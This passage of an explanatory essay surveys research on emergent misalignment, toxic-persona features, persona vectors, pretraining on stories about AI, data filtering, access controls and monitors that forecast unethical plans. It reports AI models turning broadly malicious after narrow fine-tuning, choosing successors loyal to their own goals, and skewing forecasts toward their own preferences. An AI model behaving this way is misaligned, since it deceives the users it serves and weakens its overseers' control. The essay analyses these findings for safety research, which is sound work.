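| Wrong advice, given to a GPT-4o without safety training | Yes, at a similar rate |
| Rewards for wrong answers, with no examples to copy (o3-mini) | Yes, in many subjects |
| Rewards for cheating on real coding tasks | No, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

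The first row shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the effect, since training on correct answers to the same kinds of request did no harm. Training on wrong advice also made the version without safety training broadly misaligned, so the effect isn't just safety training wearing off. Before fine-tuning, that version already gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, but only on a few narrow topics.

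Imitation explains the result of the reward experiment less well. A wrong example answer might carry traces of a villain's style that the model could copy, but a reward is a single number and carries hardly any such information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training affected something general that the model already contained.

Marks and colleagues discuss another control, in which researchers train the model on the same code but change the requests so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The model doesn't become broadly misaligned. On the persona view, the results differ because the two sets of examples imply different things about the character who wrote the code.

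Suppose a museum fine-tunes a model on patrol rotas that leave the loading dock unguarded. At first, the model gives a 99 percent chance that the Assistant is careful and a 1 percent chance that it is a saboteur. A careful assistant leaves such a gap in 1 percent of rotas, and a saboteur in 50 percent. After one rota with a gap, the chance of a saboteur is

0.01 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34 percent,

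and after two it is 96 percent. The model would then also expect the Assistant to lie about the alarms. But if the head of security had asked for rotas with a gap, to use in a drill, a careful assistant would supply them as readily as a saboteur would, and the chance would stay at 1 percent.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of this account is too strong for the evidence, though it predicts the main results correctly.

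The strength of the effect varies with the model, the data and the question. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by another group in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and was almost always coherent. In their own tests with mixed data, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code, three quarters had to be wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could partly predict, from a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning, how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. One would expect this if fine-tuning draws on characters the model already had.

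### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data, strengthened each one, and observed how the model's answers changed. From these, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

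In ordinary web text, the strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds mainly to the words of morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, such as long passages of mock bad advice.

Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, without any fine-tuning. Weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, since its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the 44 questions still detected nothing.

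These results are strong evidence that something a model learned from bad characters in text can drive its behaviour. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training data, and the feature responds to fiction and quotations unrelated to the Assistant. But while strengthening this feature produced more illegal recommendations, it didn't produce more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

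Very little further training reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on no more than 200 examples of either secure code or correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent with secure code, because of a single ambiguous answer, and to 0.5 percent with health advice.

The repair was less complete than it looks from those numbers. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels even after much more retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated subject seem to restore the old character but leave more of the narrow bad habit than examples from the same subject do. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

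### Persona vectors and later tests

Anthropic's work on persona vectors uses a simpler method. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start with a plain description of a trait and collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the average for the first group minus the average for the second:

v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

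Suppose two internal measurements average 5 and 2 when the model is being manipulative, and 1 and 2 when it isn't. The difference between these averages is the vector v = (4, 0), so only the first measurement changes with the trait. Adding a multiple of v to the model's internal activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Developers can also monitor how far the activity has moved along v to detect a change of character early.

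Marks and colleagues report that the Anthropic researchers found such vectors for "evil", for flattery and for making things up. The same vectors were involved whether a prompt or fine-tuning had brought out the trait. This suggests fine-tuning pushes the model towards a character that a prompt could also have brought out. The "evil" vector breaks down into features that respond to things like insults and psychological manipulation in pre-training text.

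Wang's team found their features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the features may be an effect of the misalignment and not a cause, although the steering results count against this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares them with random directions. It concludes that the persona directions are a pre-existing cause of the misalignment.

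Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering could return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The search shows what the features respond to, but only training a model without such stories would show whether it behaves better.

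A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this damage from a shift in the Assistant towards a bad character. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as the base model does when playing many different personas. If the Assistant still turned bad while the other characters stayed distinct, the shift wouldn't depend on the damage. The difference would matter to a museum, because a model that could no longer keep its characters apart would probably also get worse at predicting thieves, while one whose Assistant had only taken on a bad character would not.

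### Assistants make poor villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Good to be Bad* that assistants don't play villains well when asked to, even though bad data easily brings out a villain in them. The researchers tested 18 versions of leading assistants on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and included a character profile and a scene to continue.

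Another language model then listed every way in which the performance didn't fit the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. For example, errors rated 1, 1 and 2 over four turns give 5 − 2 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.4.

| Kind of character | Average score |
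|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models have trouble playing selfish characters even when those characters aren't malicious. Among the traits typical of villains, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match, while GLM-4.6, the best model in the test at playing villains, wrote a quieter battle of wits. Letting models reason before answering didn't improve their role-play.

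Yi and colleagues attribute models' weakness at playing villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Some of their evidence is consistent with this explanation. A model's general chatbot ranking did not reliably predict how well it played villains, and the Claude models, which they consider strongly safety-trained, did much worse on villains than their ranking would suggest.

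Other results fit this explanation less well. Villains marked "loyal" had a higher average penalty (3.74) than villains marked "cruel" (3.33), although no safety training discourages loyalty. Villains are also rare in fiction (2.6 percent of the characters in the full collection), and a subtle liar may be harder to write than a brave soldier. Every model in the test had been through post-training, so the study can't separate inability to portray villains from reluctance. A clearer test would score the same model before and after safety training.

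Wang's experiments suggest that reluctance explains at least part of the gap, since strengthening one feature was enough to bring out a villain in GPT-4o. But that villain was comically evil, closer to the shouting match than to a skilled manipulator. Nobody has shown that emergent misalignment brings out a capable malicious actor. A crude character could still do a lot of damage if the model playing it were good at breaking into computer networks.

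Acting is also a different task from forecasting. Bengio's psychologist can predict a sociopath without sounding like one. A model that writes poor dialogue for a con artist may still estimate well how likely the con artist is to lie to the guard, and the role-play test doesn't measure the quality of that estimate. If an assistant plays a burglar unconvincingly, a museum therefore shouldn't take that as evidence that it can't predict what burglars would do.

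### Training on stories about bad AI

Many films and novels feature an AI that turns on people to save itself. Shanahan and colleagues warned in 2023 that a chatbot trained on such stories might imitate their AI characters.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as the computer HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text mixed with about 1 percent synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

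The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios, and the researchers left out the others to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

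| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50 percent of the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent takes the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The rise also didn't carry over to the held-back questions. This is weak evidence that more stories about bad AI make a model bad. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm. The clearest result is the fall with good examples, to 9 percent overall and 6 percent on situations that the documents didn't cover.

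Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read extra stories about bad AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice's team suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

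In this work's main comparison after post-training, descriptions of malign AI made the finished assistant less malign, although Tice and colleagues say that some other ways of adding such text have a lasting bad effect. Marks and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they cite the work as showing that such descriptions make the assistant more malign. All the results come from multiple-choice questions, which measure which action a model expects an AI assistant to choose. A model might choose differently when it has a task to carry out.

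### What turns a prediction into conduct

Fine-tuning on example answers normally uses log loss, the same score as pre-training. In that narrow sense, the models fine-tuned on bad advice were still only learning to predict. They learned that the Assistant gives bad advice, and their predictions about its other answers changed to match.

Those predictions became conduct because the product sends the Assistant's lines to its users. Predicting a villain's lines in a thriller makes the thriller better, but if the same model predicts that the museum's adviser is a villain, the museum gets bad advice, and a scaffold might act on it. The harmful aim comes from the character being predicted, as it did when the museum robot copied a thief's predicted moves.

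This supports the argument's claim that further training can draw on a predictor's knowledge of harm, but it doesn't show that training on prediction is enough by itself. Betley's team chose insecure code to train the model on, and Wang's team rewarded wrong answers or strengthened a feature by hand. Tice's team came closest to testing prediction alone, because they changed only the pre-training text. But they still had to tell the model that it was an AI assistant before they could measure its character.

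Post-training may also change how a model predicts things other than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one it tends to avoid. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's sentence. In one example, where heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. They saw the same tendency across 50 variations. The base model, trained only to predict text, typically gave each side about 50 percent.

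The user's coin is not part of the Assistant's character, so a neutral predictor should have given even odds. The post-trained model biased its forecast towards the outcome the Assistant would like. Here the Assistant preferred to avoid harm, but a museum that wanted accurate odds on a burglary would have reason to worry about any such bias.

Researchers do not yet know whether a model could also develop aims that belong to none of its characters. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has turned randomly initialised networks into expert chess programs with no human characters to copy, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona. They expect more post-training to create more opportunity for this in language models. However, they also report that post-training increased greatly in 2025 and that the persona view became no less useful to them for predicting what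 assistants do.

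## What the argument means for safety measures

A developer who worries that the museum's predictor could help a thief can try to make one of the argument's premises false. A system that never learns how burglars work will predict them badly, and nobody can get a good burglary plan from it. If the system does learn this, the developer can still control who asks it questions, test what it tends to do unprompted, or get its forecasts to the guards before thieves have them.

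### Keeping the system ignorant

A gap in an AI's knowledge weakens the first premise, because the AI is no longer good at predicting everyone. It also weakens the third, because the AI can't find plans that depend on facts it lacks. The most direct way to create such a gap is to filter the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to keep them from learning biology relevant to weapons. Another language model listed key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, and a program searched all the training text for them. In the main phase of training, the researchers discarded every document the search flagged, about 8 percent of the total. In a shorter final phase, they used a milder filter, in which a small classifier checked the meaning of each flagged document and readmitted the harmless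 ones. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to the dangerous kind. A model could score 46 percent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which a model can't compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

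The alternative to filtering is unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text and preserves it on harmless text. The two worked about equally well until the models were trained again. Circuit breaking then soon wore off, even when the new text had nothing to do with biology, which suggests that unlearning hides much of the knowledge it is supposed to remove. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after training on unrelated text. When the new text was about the removed subject, they resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken models.

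Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single tokens instead of whole documents. Their filter can cut the lines about a skin disease from a report on a war and keep the rest. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size, though Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

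### Why facts are easier to withhold than planning

A filter can remove the wiring diagram of a particular alarm because few documents contain it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but has done less well against general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts.

Skill at planning is even more widespread in text, so a developer who removed every document in which somebody plans something would have little left to train on. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their classifier finds text about medicine, which isn't always the text that makes a model better at medicine. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods could also serve censors, observes that simple keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, but removing abstract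 concepts takes more sophisticated classifiers.

An experiment with children's stories shows how much a model can learn about a subject from neighbouring ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, sorted two million synthetic stories into 48 topics and withheld some topics from a small model. The model never saw the stories about deadlines, yet it predicted them as well as a model given all the data did 65 percent of the way through training. Presumably it learned most of what it needed from the other stories, including how characters pursue what they want.

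A filtered model can also use a missing fact once somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well, so they had lacked the fact but not the ability to reason with it. The researchers point out that a person who can already find the right passage gains less from the model. That is somewhat reassuring if the passage is all the person needs, but less so if the hard part is combining ten passages into a plan, because the model might still help with that.

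### An AI that doesn't model minds

An older proposal is to withhold a skill from an AI instead of facts. Arbital describes a "behaviorist genie", an advanced AI that carries out commands and understands objects and technology, but is allowed to model minds only in ways its designers have approved. It is named after the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

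The proposal undermines the first premise because such an AI would be bad at predicting thieves. The AI would also have trouble manipulating its programmers, and it would be less likely to simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to be conscious.

To follow a rule against modelling people, the AI, or somebody watching it, would have to notice every time it began to model a person, even while it was modelling something that people only partly affect. For example, the wear on a museum's door handles and the temperature of its galleries both depend on how visitors behave. If people had to approve each new subject, they might face a request every second. The rule would also stop the AI from learning what its users want by understanding them, which is the most obvious way to learn it. A language model could hardly follow the rule, because people wrote most of its training text and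 predicting that text means predicting them.

Even a perfect version of the genie would leave much of the danger in place. It couldn't guess which entrance a thief would choose, but it could work out which wall is weakest and what tool would get through it. A thief using the AI would already have his own goal, so he wouldn't need it to understand thieves. Paul Christiano commented on the page that the idea seemed so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about while more urgent problems remained.

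### Limiting who may ask

Access controls leave the first three premises in place and address the fourth. The system keeps its knowledge of harmful plans, but the developer decides who can use that knowledge.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in those fields, and according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), only certain American organisations can use it.

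Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the safeguards in the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a request to Fable 5 looked risky, the system passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The ability these controls restrict is substantial. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy network on every completed run. Any limits OpenAI places on cyber requests have to keep malicious users from using that ability while leaving it useful to legitimate users.

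No method of choosing users is perfect. Suppose 10,000 people apply for the unrestricted version and 10 of them are malicious. If the developer's checks reject 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 5 percent of the honest ones, one malicious person gets in and about 500 honest people don't. Whether one malicious user is too many depends on how much harm a single user can do. The checks also do nothing to stop the system from pursuing an aim of its own, which is the route in the fourth premise that needs no malicious user.

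Roland and colleagues combine controlled access with ignorance. They add small modules to a network's shared core, one for each sensitive subject, and each layer then computes

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 if not. When the training text is about virology, the training program always updates the virology module but updates the core only about half the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can switch it off for most users.

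Researchers tried this on a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module switched off, the model performed about as poorly on that subject as a model trained without text about it. A developer could offer five versions of a model this way after one training run instead of five. An ordinary safeguard restricts what users can get from a model that still contains the knowledge, whereas switching off a module removes most of that knowledge from the user's version. But planning is useful for nearly every subject, so it would stay in the core that all users share.

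### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over who uses it. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that further training can also undo a model's refusals, usually within a few hundred steps. Of the measures discussed so far, only the model's lack of knowledge stays in place once the weights are published.

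Later work suggests that someone who has the missing data can soon undo a model's ignorance. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. On one task, from the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. So the filter was selective, and its effect grew with model size. Yet training the largest filtered model on the removed sequences restored its performance with $47 to $79 of computing.

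Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars if the right text were available. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the text is the real obstacle. Their biology documents and test questions came from a project that cost more than 200,000 dollars, and documents with dangerous details would probably be harder to assemble. How well filtering protects a public model therefore depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to find, and filtering would do little to hide information available in any good library.

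### Measuring capability and propensity separately

Testing a system shows which of the argument's premises hold for it, but doesn't make any of them false. Developers need separate tests of capability and propensity because it's easy to mistake one for the other in a single test.

Anthropic's *System Card* for the 5.1 models reports improvements in coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning for the single model underlying Mythos and Fable, and separately describes the safeguards that make Fable decline certain tasks. Suppose an evaluator asks both versions a question about attacking a network, and Mythos answers while Fable declines. Fable's refusal can't mean that the underlying model is unable to answer, because Mythos uses the same model and answered.

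A poor answer can also mislead an evaluator. If Axios' account is right, an evaluator who asked Fable 5 risky questions would have been grading Opus 4.8's replies.

A model may refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. The models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove medical tokens declined new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, apparently because they had learned to decline anything unfamiliar.

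Suppose the museum puts 100 questions about burglary to two assistants, first as their developers sell them and then with the safeguards off.

| | Questions refused | Useful answers as sold | Useful answers with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled assistant that refuses | 98 | 2 | 90 |
| Ignorant assistant that tries to help | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Anyone who counts only the useful answers each model gives in the version sold to customers will rate the two models equally safe. The difference between them matters if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the weights.

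To measure capability, evaluators have to try hard to bring it out. Roland and colleagues retrain each model on a small sample of text about the removed subject, about half a million tokens, and record its best score. If the ability returns immediately, the model had been suppressing it. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on more text would partly restore the ability even in filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues caution that such tests give only a lower bound on what a determined person could achieve.

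Propensity tests can miss harmful behaviour because it may be rare. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would lead to about 3,000 harmful acts. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model might cause harm only in a situation that no tester thought of.

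### Judging where a course of action is heading

The predictor's ability to find harmful plans can also be used for defence. Rangers do this with the poaching maps, and the Scientist AI's guardrail would do it with each answer. It is harder to recognise a plan from its early steps, when each still looks innocent. For example, the museum's night manager might ask for the roofers' schedule, then take a camera down for cleaning, then swap two guards' shifts, each of which is routine on its own.

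*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can do this. It contains 1,000 courses of action of five to ten steps each, in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. For each task, GPT-5-mini wrote one honest version and one with a hidden unethical aim. In one example, a university publishes its admission criteria, adjusts how much each counts and discusses which applicants would suit which professors, all to let in candidates it has already chosen. The model being tested sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the course of action will end.

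The score is F1, which combines P, the share of warnings that are correct, with R, the share of unethical cases that get a warning:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Half the cases are unethical, so a monitor that warned about every case would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.667. Two of the smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, averaged exactly that score. People averaged 0.907, but that excludes participants who scored below 0.3, and the rest agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. Models built to detect unsafe content scored lowest, at 0.26 or below, probably because they had learned from openly harmful examples.

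Similar scores can result from very different mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many warnings would be correct if 8 percent of cases were unethical.

| Model | F1 | Unethical cases missed | Warnings that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| The same model with reasoning | 0.588 | 52% | 88% |
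| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 cases, 80 of them unethical, Gemma3-27B would catch about 69 of the 80 and raise roughly 130 false alarms. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but miss about 25 unethical cases. The researchers set a lenient standard for a useful monitor. It could miss no more than a quarter of unethical cases, and at least 70 percent of its warnings had to be right. None of the seven models they compared met this standard.

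*PreAct-Bench* takes its 8 percent from estimates of how many messages to chatbots are malicious, for lack of a better figure. Unethical cases would be far rarer among a museum's staff. If one case in a thousand were unethical, fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's warnings would be correct, and the guards would soon ignore them.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before they answered usually made them worse. In their written reasoning, they mostly judged each step separately or trusted anything that looked like official procedure. But reasoning brought their estimates of how likely a bad ending was closer to people's, so it may help a monitor that reports probabilities more than one that must give a yes-or-no answer. Giving early warnings was also much harder. On the academic cases, Gemma3-27B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.25 when it saw only the first 40 percent of the innocent steps.

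These results probably understate what the best current systems can do, since GPT-5.4 was the most advanced model the researchers could use. But they may overstate how well the same models would do outside the test, because one language model wrote all the cases and a real night manager wouldn't write his steps in a list.

### Who gains more from the same forecast

A forecast of how a thief would enter the museum helps the thief choose an entrance and helps the guards choose where to stand. *PreAct-Bench* measures only the defender's side. We can compare both sides in the guarding game, where goods worth 3 are behind door A and goods worth 1 are behind door B. Without forecasts, the museum loses 0.75 a night on average.

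If the thief gets a perfect forecast of where the guard will stand, the thief takes 1 on the three nights in four when the guard covers A and 3 on the other night, so the average loss rises from 0.75 to 1.5. If the guard gets a perfect forecast of the thief's choice instead, the average loss falls by the same amount, to zero.

That changes once each side knows what information the other has. A guard who knows about the leak can stand at door A every night and lose only 1, which cuts the thief's gain to 0.25. The thief can't do anything similar, because a guard who always knows which door he will try always stops him. Prediction favours the defender in this game, but only because one guard can block either door in time.

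Even after defenders fix some weaknesses, the attacker often has the advantage. If a predictor lists ten ways into the building and the museum can afford to repair six, the thief needs only one of the other four. The thief also knows his own aim, while the guards have to pick him out from thousands of ordinary visitors, which causes false alarms. A museum with no security staff may never use the predictor at all.

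But defenders have advantages too. The museum knows its building better than an outsider does, so it can ask a more precise question and get a better answer. A repair stops every later thief who would have used that weakness, and a software company can send the same repair to all its customers. A written plan also helps a locksmith who only needs to know which lock to change more than it helps a novice who lacks the practical skill to carry it out, as in the laboratory trial. This last advantage is smaller for a computer network, because the attacker's software can carry out the plan itself.

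Much then depends on who gets the forecast first. If the thief needs a week to prepare and the museum needs a month to replace the skylight, giving both the same forecast on the same day helps the thief, but giving it to the museum two months earlier leaves time for the repair. This is a good reason to let defenders use a new model before everyone else, and Axios reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The head start helps only organisations that are in the group and finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download usually trail the leading closed models by six to twelve months.
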